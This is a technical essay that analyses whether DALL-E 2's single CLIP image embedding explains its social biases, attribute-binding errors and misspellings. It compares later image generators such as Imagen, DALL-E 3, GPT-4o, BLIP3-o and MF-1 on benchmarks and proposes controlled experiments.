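The simplest explanation for these biases doesn't require any bias in CLIP. The prior learns which image embeddings go with which captions. If 70% of the training pictures for "a CEO" show men, an accurate prior will generate the embedding of a man 70% of the time. This only requires the embedding to encode apparent gender, which seems likely, since the web captions CLIP learned from often contain words like "man" and "woman". unCLIP would then default to men as often as any other generator trained on the same pictures.

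CLIP could then strengthen the default when the system takes two embeddings from the diffusion prior and keeps the one that better matches the text embedding $z_t$. When most CEOs in the data are men, a man in the picture helps identify the right caption, so training encourages CLIP to place "a CEO" closer to pictures of men.

The contrastive loss even suggests how much closer. With enough data and capacity, the loss is lowest when a difference in similarity reflects how much more likely one picture is to have the caption than the other. If men are 7/3 times as likely to have it, then at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 the gap is

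$$0.01\times\ln\frac{7}{3}\approx 0.0085$$

A difference of 0.0085 is small, but it could decide between two otherwise similar embeddings. If it always did, the system would draw a woman only when both embeddings were of women, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the share of men would rise from 70% to 91%. In practice the two embeddings will also differ in pose, clothing and background, which may often matter more and keep the share closer to 70%.

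With the autoregressive prior, the dot-product token could have the same effect, because OpenAI sets it for a better-than-average match with the caption.

Bias could also arise from information missing from the embedding. If the embedding recorded "a person in a suit at a desk" but recorded skin tone poorly, the decoder would have to fill in a skin tone, and would tend towards whatever was most common in similar training pictures. Guidance on the decoder could then make skin tones more uniform across samples. CLIP's loss does little to encourage recording skin tone when captions don't mention it, but the embedding may still contain that information. A linear probe on the embeddings of labelled photos could test whether it does.

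### Why the embedding might reduce bias

On the other hand, guiding only the decoder should preserve the mix of men and women in the prior's embeddings, just as it preserves the mix of viewpoints in the rose pictures. In the example with 70% men, GLIDE at a guidance scale of 3 would produce 93% men, while unCLIP would stay at about 70% if the choice between two embeddings had no effect.

People judged unCLIP's pictures to be more diverse than GLIDE's, but this doesn't establish that unCLIP is less biased. They compared grids of pictures for ordinary captions, and many of those pictures had no people in them. A grid of vases, for example, can be more diverse because the vases have different shapes. Ramesh and colleagues also published no counts of apparent gender or skin tone.

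The argument also depends on settings that differ between systems. OpenAI hasn't published the guidance settings for the production version of DALL-E 2. Karlo's default settings guide the prior as well as the decoder, which brings back the exaggeration. A prior like Kandinsky's linear one, which returns a single embedding per caption, could be even worse because it can't alternate between embeddings of men and women.

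### An experiment that would isolate the embedding

Ramesh and colleagues left open how the new architecture affects the way the model learns biases from its data, and called for more research. The most direct test would be to train two systems on the same images, filtered and weighted the same way. One would generate a CLIP image embedding first, and the other would work directly from the caption. The research versions of unCLIP and GLIDE already come close to this.

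unCLIP's CLIP model was trained on many images that the decoder wasn't, so it may contain associations that the decoder's dataset lacks. Nichol and colleagues saw something like this when they used a CLIP model trained on unfiltered images to steer the small GLIDE model, which had no people in its training data. Together, the two models could produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. CLIP produced images of about the same quality with another public diffusion model, so this wasn't specific to GLIDE. A clean experiment would train CLIP on the same filtered images as the rest of the system.

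Researchers would then give both systems prompts such as "a CEO" and "a nurse". People who don't know which system made each picture would record the apparent gender and skin tone of the person shown. If 80% of one system's pictures showed men and 90% of the other's did, the researchers would need about 200 pictures from each system for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to test several guidance scales, or they might mistake an effect of guidance for an effect of the embedding.

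If the systems differed, three further tests could find out where the difference arises:

1. Run a probe for apparent gender on the prior's embeddings, before the decoder draws anything. If 90% of the embeddings are already of men, the decoder isn't responsible.
2. Keep the first embedding each time instead of choosing between two. If the share of men falls, the comparison with $z_t$ was adding to the bias.
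3. Give the decoder embeddings of real photos of female CEOs. If it draws men, either the embedding lacks the information or the decoder doesn't use it.

The third test resembles the reconstructions that Ramesh and colleagues used for attribute binding. If similar reconstructions showed social bias, they would be much stronger evidence that the bias comes from the CLIP embedding than the biases in CLIP's labels are.

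### OpenAI rewrites the prompts

On July 18, 2022, two days before the paid beta began, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the world's diversity. The announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, says that OpenAI applies the technique "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter", but doesn't explain how it works.

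Within days, users inferred that OpenAI was adding words to the end of their prompts by giving DALL-E 2 unfinished sentences. The researcher Richard Zhang asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). A request for pixel art of a person with a sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE". Andy Baio ran a similar test with "a sign that spells". The obvious explanation was that DALL-E 2 was treating the added words as the text for the sign.

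DALL-E 2's poor spelling made this evidence more convincing, since a system that turns "deep learning" into "Deinp Lerpt" is unlikely to produce "BLACK MALE" by chance. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text that isn't in the prompt.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the practice. When a prompt describes a generic person, the system adds a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". This doesn't require changing the prior or the decoder.

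OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It didn't publish the two percentages, the prompts or the number of users. If the figure compares two shares of users, the first can't have been above about 8%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or only from 1% to 12%. Either would be an improvement, but at 12% most users would still not have said that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The figure also reflects only whether users thought such people appeared, not whether the mix resembled the world's population.

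### What the rewriting reveals about the cause

The success of such a simple fix suggests that DALL-E 2 could already produce a picture of a Black female CEO, but was unlikely to do so when the prompt didn't specify race or gender. If CLIP embeddings couldn't represent her, or the decoder couldn't draw her, adding two words to the prompt would do little.

These defaults differ from attribute binding errors, which can occur even when the prompt specifies everything. A user who asks for "a female CEO" will generally get one, but a user who asks for a red cube on top of a blue cube may get the wrong picture. The binding error seems to involve what the embedding can easily express, while the default depends on which embeddings the prior tends to choose, a tendency it gets mainly from its training pairs.

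However, the added words also reach the decoder directly, through its caption input, so the decoder could in principle be correcting an embedding of a man. That seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the caption input did little to correct the colours of the cubes.

The fix might work less well in pictures with several people. If the system adds "female" to a prompt about a doctor and a patient, DALL-E 2 has to apply the word to the right person, which it does badly. "Black" could also affect the colour of clothes or furniture. These predictions are based on DALL-E 2's other faults and need testing.

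Rewriting prompts also can't remove biases that don't depend on the race or gender of a generic person. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) examined DALL-E with the safeguards in place. Prompts about occupations now produced people with a range of skin tones and with both masculine and feminine features. With other prompts, DALL-E still seemed unable to separate race, nationality and wealth. The system is unlikely to add anything to a prompt that already specifies a nationality, and the stereotype may be in the house or clothes instead of the person.

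The paper's examples all came from the first page of results, so finding them didn't require searching through many pictures. But the paper doesn't give rates for these prompts, so we can't tell from it how much the rewriting helped overall.

### Is changing the prompt a real solution?

Critics objected to both the method and the secrecy. New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests, and OpenAI declined. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told the magazine that without transparency the public can't judge how biased such a model is. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that makes the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data.

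Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder was more positive. In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, Fiesler called the change "better than nothing" and suggested that the output may matter more than the process behind it, since people see only the pictures. This seems right for a user who wants a picture of a firefighter. It's less reassuring for anyone who builds on the underlying model without OpenAI's prompt rewriting, because that model still has the old defaults.

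Offert and Phan (2022) make a broader criticism in *A Sign That Spells*, writing that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They see this as a sign that developers now treat large image models as complete pictures of visual culture, and as harder to improve than users' requests. They also argue that the word "bias" obscures the specific problem, which is that the system treats whiteness as the default and everyone else as different. Documents like the system card rarely name whiteness.

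Offert and Phan argue that DALL-E 2 is portraying, with "devastating accuracy", the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture, rather than making a statistical error. This fits the evidence that the defaults start in the training images. But the portrait isn't fully accurate, because filtering and guidance can both exaggerate a majority in the data, bringing the pictures close to uniform. A system that matched the proportions in its data would still draw too many white male CEOs, but fewer than one that exaggerates.

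They also connect the problem to how such models compress images into learned features, encoding a concept like race as numbers and later reproducing it as if it had no history. An embedding of 1,024 numbers is a good example. But GLIDE also learns its own internal features from the same kind of data, so this criticism would apply to it too.

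## Do the failures follow the CLIP embedding into later systems?

The failures only partly follow the CLIP embedding into later systems. Generators that don't use a single CLIP image embedding as their target now bind attributes and spell much better than DALL-E 2 did. But early versions of Stable Diffusion didn't use one either, and they scored lower than DALL-E 2 on binding. Newer systems that again generate CLIP-like features, with many vectors for each picture, score about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark.

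If the single vector caused most of DALL-E 2's binding errors, other systems with a single vector should make them too, and otherwise similar systems without one should make fewer. But few systems are otherwise similar, because developers usually changed the text encoder, captions, training images and model size along with the target.

### Imagen and DrawBench

Google's Imagen, published a month after DALL-E 2, generates pictures from the output of the language model T5. To compare it with other systems, Saharia and colleagues wrote DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, positions and text. One prompt, "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter", swaps the usual sizes of the two objects. Human raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on DrawBench for both image quality and match to the prompt.

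Imagen doesn't generate a CLIP image embedding, but its text encoder and training data also differ from DALL-E 2's. Google's experiments suggest the text encoder matters a good deal. When Saharia and colleagues replaced T5 with CLIP's text encoder in Imagen, the two versions did about equally well on MS-COCO captions, but raters preferred the T5 version on DrawBench. Neither version generated a CLIP image embedding, so the embedding can't explain the difference. Enlarging the text encoder also improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion model did.

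Some of Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2 may therefore come from T5. The overall preference also covers all kinds of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often either system puts a colour on the wrong object.

Dropping the CLIP embedding does not fix spelling errors either. The generators that Liu and colleagues built with T5 did not use a CLIP embedding, and they still misspelt many common words.

### DALL-E 3 and better captions

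For DALL-E 3, OpenAI concentrated on the captions in the training data. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) argues that web captions usually name the main subject and leave out much of the rest. They often omit the number of objects, their positions, colours and sizes, and any text shown in the picture. DALL-E 2 has trouble with much the same details. A generator can hardly learn which words determine the colour of a cube or the letters on a sign from captions that don't mention them.

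OpenAI therefore trained a model to write captions and applied it to the whole training set. It then trained DALL-E 3 on 95% generated captions and 5% original ones. The generated captions describe the background, colours, style and visible text as well as the subject.

The captioner is a language model that receives CLIP's representation of an image, and it can describe details such as a patchwork quilt in blue, yellow and white. CLIP features evidently retain enough information for it to name some colours and the objects they belong to. This is only indirect evidence about unCLIP's single embedding, however, because the captioner may receive several vectors for each picture.

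Betker and colleagues trained otherwise identical T5-conditioned diffusion models for 500,000 steps each on different kinds of caption, and measured the CLIP similarity between each generated image and its prompt. Training on detailed captions raised the score slightly when the prompts were ordinary captions, from about 26.8 to 27.1, and much more when the prompts were detailed too.

This experiment is well controlled, but CLIP scores measure binding poorly. If a generator learned to put colours on the right objects, its CLIP score might barely change. The result is good evidence that better captions improve the overall match between image and text, but it can't show how much they improve binding.

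The finished DALL-E 3 did much better than DALL-E 2 on tests that don't rely on CLIP. GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged the DrawBench pictures, and another vision model answered questions about the T2I-CompBench pictures:

| Test | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, short prompts | 49.0% | 46.9% | 70.4% |
| DrawBench, long prompts | 52.4% | 51.1% | 81.0% |
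| T2I-CompBench, colour | 59.2% | 61.9% | 81.1% |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 54.7% | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 63.7% | 55.2% | 80.7% |

The middle column, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), is the most useful for judging the embedding because SDXL uses CLIP text encoders but doesn't generate a CLIP image embedding. It did about as well as DALL-E 2 overall, scoring slightly higher on colour and lower on texture. Removing the image embedding step is therefore not enough to produce DALL-E 3's results.

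The long prompts also help test Gwern's suggestion that a fixed-size embedding can't hold a detailed description. Longer prompts added 10.6 points to DALL-E 3's score but only 3.4 to DALL-E 2's, as we'd expect if that were true. But they added only 4.2 to SDXL's, even though SDXL doesn't have to fit the picture into a single vector. A simpler explanation for DALL-E 3's larger gain is that it was trained on long captions.

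OpenAI has disclosed only part of DALL-E 3's design. Betker and colleagues describe it as a larger version of the T5-conditioned models in the caption experiment, "with several other improvements", which suggests that it doesn't use a CLIP image embedding as its target. They also warn against attributing the whole improvement over DALL-E 2 to the captions, because they didn't have the time or computing power to test the other changes separately. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 also rewrites the user's request into a more detailed prompt, according to the DALL-E 3 system card. The new prompt can spell out a relation that the image model would otherwise get wrong.

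The evidence on DALL-E 3's spelling is less precise. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI announced "significant improvements over DALL·E 2" in generating text, but gave no error rate in that announcement. *DALLE 3 Explained* notes that text and spatial layouts still sometimes went wrong. Captions that quote the words in a picture should help a model learn to draw them. T5 may also help, though it receives tokens instead of letters.

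### Other systems with a single vector

Karlo and Kandinsky 2 kept unCLIP's target, a single CLIP image embedding. Patel and colleagues list their T2I-CompBench scores beside those of DALL-E 2 and two early versions of Stable Diffusion:

| System | Single CLIP image vector? | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.416 | 0.125 |
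| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | No | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | Yes | 0.465 | 0.473 | 0.561 | 0.122 |
| Karlo | Yes | 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.589 | 0.134 |
| DALL-E 2 | Yes | 0.575 | 0.546 | 0.637 | 0.128 |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Yes | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.576 | 0.191 |

DALL-E 2's scores here are within 0.02 of those that Betker and colleagues report, so the two tables are roughly comparable.

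All four systems with the vector beat both versions of Stable Diffusion on shape and texture, and three of them beat both on colour. If the single vector were the main obstacle to binding, one would expect them to do worse. All the systems did badly on spatial relations. DALL-E 2 scored about the same as Stable Diffusion on these, so trouble with phrases like "on top of" isn't specific to unCLIP.

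The systems that use the CLIP image embedding are also bigger. Stable Diffusion has 0.9 billion parameters in Patel and colleagues' count, the open unCLIP systems have around 2 billion and DALL-E 2 has 4.5 billion. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on 2 billion pairs, compared with 115 million for Karlo. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the embedding's effect any better than the comparisons with Imagen and DALL-E 3 do.

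The benchmark may also reward including every object in the prompt, which CLIP embeddings do well. A picture fails a colour question if the object is missing, just as it does if the object has the wrong colour. For a prompt with two objects in two colours, a generator that always draws both objects but assigns the two colours by coin toss would get half the pictures right, while one that always assigns colours correctly but leaves out an object 60% of the time would get only 40% right. Marcus and colleagues observed that DALL-E 2 usually included all the objects when a prompt named two or three. It could therefore outscore Stable Diffusion on this test and still be worse at assigning colours to the objects it draws. Counting only the pictures that contain every object would show whether it is worse, but these published scores don't separate those pictures from the rest.

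High scores on this kind of benchmark also don't guarantee realistic pictures, as Dell'Erba and Bagdanov found with Kandinsky 2.2's decoder.

Kandinsky 2.2 is nevertheless evidence that a single vector can convey a fair amount about attributes. Its decoder receives no caption, so when it follows the colours in a prompt, that information must have come through the embedding. Patel and colleagues report that decoders with and without text input give comparable results when the image embedding is accurate. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that captions did little to help DALL-E 2's decoder.

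Kandinsky's colour score rose from 0.465 in version 2.1 to 0.577 in version 2.2, which uses a larger CLIP model. Both versions generate one vector, so the number of vectors can't explain the improvement. The choice of CLIP model and how well the prior and decoder use the vector must matter too.

Since T2I-CompBench doesn't score spelling, these figures can't settle whether Karlo and Kandinsky share that fault with DALL-E 2.

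### GPT-4o and ChatGPT Images

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with one built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as an autoregressive model and DALL-E as a diffusion model. Like unCLIP's autoregressive prior, the new generator produces its output one part at a time, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the addendum what the parts are.

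OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says that the model learned from images and text together and then went through "aggressive post-training". OpenAI claims that the model renders text accurately, has "tighter binding of objects to their traits and relations", and can handle 10 to 20 different objects, while other systems struggle with about five to eight.

GenEval, an outside benchmark, supports the claim about binding. It checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, with the right numbers, colours and positions. Its colour attribution category asks for two objects, each in its own colour, so it resembles the test with the cubes. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o's score as 0.71 in this category and 0.84 overall.

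GPT-4o differs, or may differ, from DALL-E 2 in its target, text processing, training data and post-training, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered. It also isn't a clear example of a system without CLIP features, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the model generates some sort of image features before the final picture.

OpenAI discloses still less about the next two generations, and neither system card describes the architecture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports better instruction following and "dense text". It also introduces a thinking mode, which can reason about a prompt and search the web before making the picture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the training data in general terms and reports more accurate infographics.

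One of the safety tests for version 2.5 suggests how much text in generated pictures has improved. OpenAI gave the image model questions written for language models and told it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer. Graders marked the answer as it appeared in the picture. The test would make little sense with DALL-E 2, which struggled to write two words on a sign. But OpenAI doesn't report spelling accuracy, and a wrong answer could reflect either poor knowledge or poor lettering.

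Social bias also persists in these later systems. When OpenAI tested prompts for individuals that didn't specify gender or race, 86% of the people DALL-E 3 generated appeared male and 90% appeared white, compared with 79% and 67% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had earlier described DALL-E 3's default as white, young and female, so whether the bias favors men or women seems to depend on the prompts or on how GPT-4 rewrites them.

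### BLIP3-o generates CLIP features again

*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) returned to unCLIP's approach of generating a CLIP representation first and then using a diffusion decoder to turn it into pixels. The important difference is that BLIP3-o represents each picture with 64 vectors, whatever its resolution, while unCLIP uses one.

With 64 vectors, the system doesn't have to combine a whole scene into a single vector. For the sample prompt "a blue BMW parked in front of a yellow brick wall", some vectors could describe the blue car and others the yellow wall, though the actual division may not be this neat.

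BLIP3-o also changed how the prompt is read, using Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. The larger version of BLIP3-o uses a frozen Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Extra learned inputs, placed after the prompt, collect the information needed for the picture. A diffusion transformer with 1.4 billion trainable parameters then generates the CLIP features from the results. Qwen had already learned a great deal about language and pictures, whereas unCLIP's prior had only the captions in its training set and a CLIP text encoder to learn from.

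Chen and colleagues chose this design after comparing three options. All three used the same small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, and about 25 million training images:

1. CLIP features with mean squared error as the loss
2. CLIP features with flow matching
3. VAE features with flow matching

### CLIP features compared with VAE features

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, one that compresses a picture into features and one that rebuilds the picture from them. The features have to preserve colours, edges and textures well enough to reproduce the pixels, including details that no caption would mention. Stable Diffusion generates these features. CLIP's features are less suited to exact reconstruction, so a decoder working from them has to supply more of the picture.

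When both versions were trained with flow matching, the one using CLIP features scored better than the one using VAE features on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts, but it had a worse FID. Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model learns to produce CLIP's features more easily than low-level ones. They put little weight on the FID result because GPT-4o, which people regard as one of the best systems, got a poor FID of about 30 on the same set of pictures.

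The CLIP version's advantage on GenEval is some evidence against the theory that CLIP's training makes its features a poor target for binding attributes to objects. If those features mostly lacked information about which attribute belongs to which object, a system that generates them should follow prompts worse than one that generates VAE features. But GenEval's total also includes counting and drawing the right object, and the published comparison doesn't give a separate result for colour attribution. Some of the advantage could also come from the second diffusion model that the CLIP version uses to turn its features into a picture, which the VAE version doesn't need.

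### Flow matching compared with mean squared error

The other contrast is in how the system learns to generate the features. Mean squared error favours a single average prediction for each prompt, a problem that unCLIP's diffusion prior avoids. When Chen and colleagues trained BLIP3-o with mean squared error, its pictures for a given prompt were nearly identical.

Flow matching starts from random noise $x_0$ and learns how to move it towards the real features $x_1$. Training picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

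$$x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$$

The network then has to predict the direction of travel, $x_1-x_0$, from the mixture and the condition q that the language model provides:

$$L_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\|v_\theta(x_t,q,t)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2\right]$$

For example, if the noise is (0.2, 0.4) and the real features are (1, 0), the halfway point is (0.6, 0.2) and the correct direction is (0.8, −0.4). To generate a picture, the system starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

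With CLIP features, flow matching produced more variety and better prompt following than mean squared error. The better prompt following may be relevant to binding, because mean squared error trains a model to predict averages, and an average of a picture with a red cube on top and one with a blue cube on top would match neither arrangement. But averaging can't be why DALL-E 2 mixed up attributes, since unCLIP's diffusion prior already generated samples instead of averages.

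### BLIP3-o's results on binding and text

The larger BLIP3-o scored 0.84 on GenEval in Chen and colleagues' tests and 0.83 when Xie and colleagues reran it with 12 random seeds. It scored 0.67 on colour attribution, close to GPT-4o's 0.71. A system that generates CLIP features can therefore put colours on the right objects fairly often.

Several differences in training data could each account for part of BLIP3-o's advantage over DALL-E 2. After the main training, Chen and colleagues tuned BLIP3-o on about 60,000 prompts and pictures, many of them made by GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues warn that this dataset can inflate GenEval scores because some of its prompts follow the benchmark's templates. BLIP3-o may also have learned from GPT-4o's pictures how to arrange simple scenes with two objects. The captions in its main training set were also better than unCLIP's and averaged about 120 tokens.

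Before the tuning, BLIP3-o had trouble spelling even simple text, such as the word "Salesforce" written on a street. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the limited size of the training set and added roughly 10,000 examples of simple text. Their sample prompts for the finished system include "Deep Learning" on a metal road sign, nearly the same test that unCLIP failed, and single words such as "Transformer" and "Diffusion". These are short, selected examples without an error rate, so they can't show whether BLIP3-o would spell a whole sentence correctly or how much its spelling depends on familiar words.

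If the extra examples did improve spelling, the CLIP target was probably not the main obstacle, since it stayed the same. That would fit Materzyńska and colleagues' evidence that CLIP's features contain a good deal of information about letters.

### Features from other image encoders

Researchers are still training models to generate an encoder's features. *Multimodal Flow* (Tao, Wang et al., 2026) presents MF-1, which generates both text and pictures by flow matching. For pictures, it learns to generate the grid of features that SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like encoder, produces from an image. The grid keeps the image's spatial layout, which a single summary vector has no direct way to represent.

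MF-1's main network has 1.6 billion parameters and takes prompts encoded by T5-small, one of the smallest T5 models. MF-1 scored 0.82 on GenEval. The table compares it with some of the other systems, using scores listed by Tao and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. FLUX-dev is a 12-billion-parameter image generator from Black Forest Labs.

| System | What it generates | Position | Colour attribution | GenEval overall |
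|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | VAE features | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| FLUX-dev | VAE features | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| MF-1 | Grid of SigLIP 2 features | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| BLIP3-o | 64 CLIP vectors | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

FLUX-dev is far larger than MF-1 and doesn't have to generate CLIP-like features, but it still gets fewer than half of the colour attribution prompts right, so binding errors are evidently common even without a CLIP target. SDXL also scores low, and it was about level with DALL-E 2 on T2I-CompBench, so DALL-E 2 would probably do much worse than BLIP3-o on GenEval too.

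Small differences in such tables mean little. Tao and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 3 Medium a colour attribution score of 0.36, while Xie and colleagues give a model of the same name and size 0.60. That gap is larger than the one between MF-1 and GPT-4o.

Tao and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, keeping the model and training budget similar and changing only the features the model generates. They compared SigLIP 2, DINOv2, two kinds of VAE features and raw pixels. DINOv2 was best for image generation, and SigLIP 2 gave the best balance between generating images and describing them. The VAE features did worse than both encoders.

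DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so generators don't need features trained to match text. They seem to benefit from a representation that captures the content of a picture without every detail of its pixels. This weakens the argument for CLIP in particular as the target, although DINOv2 wasn't available to OpenAI in 2022.

MF-1's GenEval score also depends heavily on training. A version with the same target and network, trained on the same total amount of data but without the general training on text and pictures, scored 0.53 instead of 0.82. Tao and colleagues' main evaluations cover image generation and understanding but include no dedicated spelling test, so MF-1's results don't show whether the spelling failures persist.

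### Teaching a generator to use the features

Xie and colleagues used encoder features as input instead of as a target. They gave several models the features of an existing picture and had them reconstruct it. The models kept the main subject but distorted the layout, textures and colours, somewhat as unCLIP's decoder mixed up the colours of two objects.

Xie and colleagues then trained the models to reconstruct pictures from these features. They used no captions for the reconstruction, and in most cases they kept the image encoder frozen. Afterwards the models also followed ordinary text prompts better. Colour attribution scores on GenEval rose from 41.6% to 70.3% for OpenUni, an open model, and from 63.4% to 72.6% for BAGEL, a larger one.

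The encoder didn't change, so the frozen features must already have contained much of the missing information, which the models hadn't learned to use. Xie and colleagues give a related example, which has nothing to do with using a single vector. Models can recognise yellow broccoli in a photo but draw it green when asked for "a yellow broccoli". They suggest that captions seldom mention the colour of broccoli, so a generator learns to make it green whatever the prompt asks for.

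unCLIP's decoder is a revealing contrast. Reconstructing pictures from CLIP embeddings was its main training task, and it still mixed up attributes. The models in Xie and colleagues' experiment received a sequence of feature vectors for each picture, and a mere 27 GPU hours of training was enough for one of them to improve substantially. This suggests that the single vector really did make the task harder. It isn't proof, because the encoders and generators differ in many other ways.

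### Which change made the difference?

The evidence for the text encoder is the most direct, because Google changed the encoder within Imagen, which had no CLIP image embedding. Liu and colleagues' experiments provide similarly direct evidence for spelling. Better captions probably help with both faults, but OpenAI's controlled test used CLIP to measure their effect, and its comparison of DALL-E 3 with DALL-E 2 changed too many other things. The effect of scale is hard to separate from the effects of the text encoder and captions. FLUX-dev is a large model that still binds attributes poorly, and the much smaller MF-1 does better.

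CLIP features in general now seem less likely to be the cause of the failures than they did in 2022. BLIP3-o and MF-1 do well with features from CLIP and SigLIP 2, and in both projects' own comparisons, those features led to better prompt following than VAE features. Neither project tested a single vector from the same encoder, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from using many vectors.

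The comparison between unCLIP and GLIDE is still better evidence about the single vector than anything from the later systems, even though it rests on a few pictures of cubes. An experiment with a modern version of BLIP3-o could improve on it quite easily. Researchers would train one copy to generate 64 CLIP vectors and another to generate a single vector from the same encoder, with the same captions, language model and amount of training. Each copy would need a decoder trained for its own kind of target. They would then count swapped colours among the pictures that contain both objects, and wrong letters among the pictures that contain a sign. Decoding the features of real photos would also show whether any extra errors come from generating the features or from turning them into a picture.
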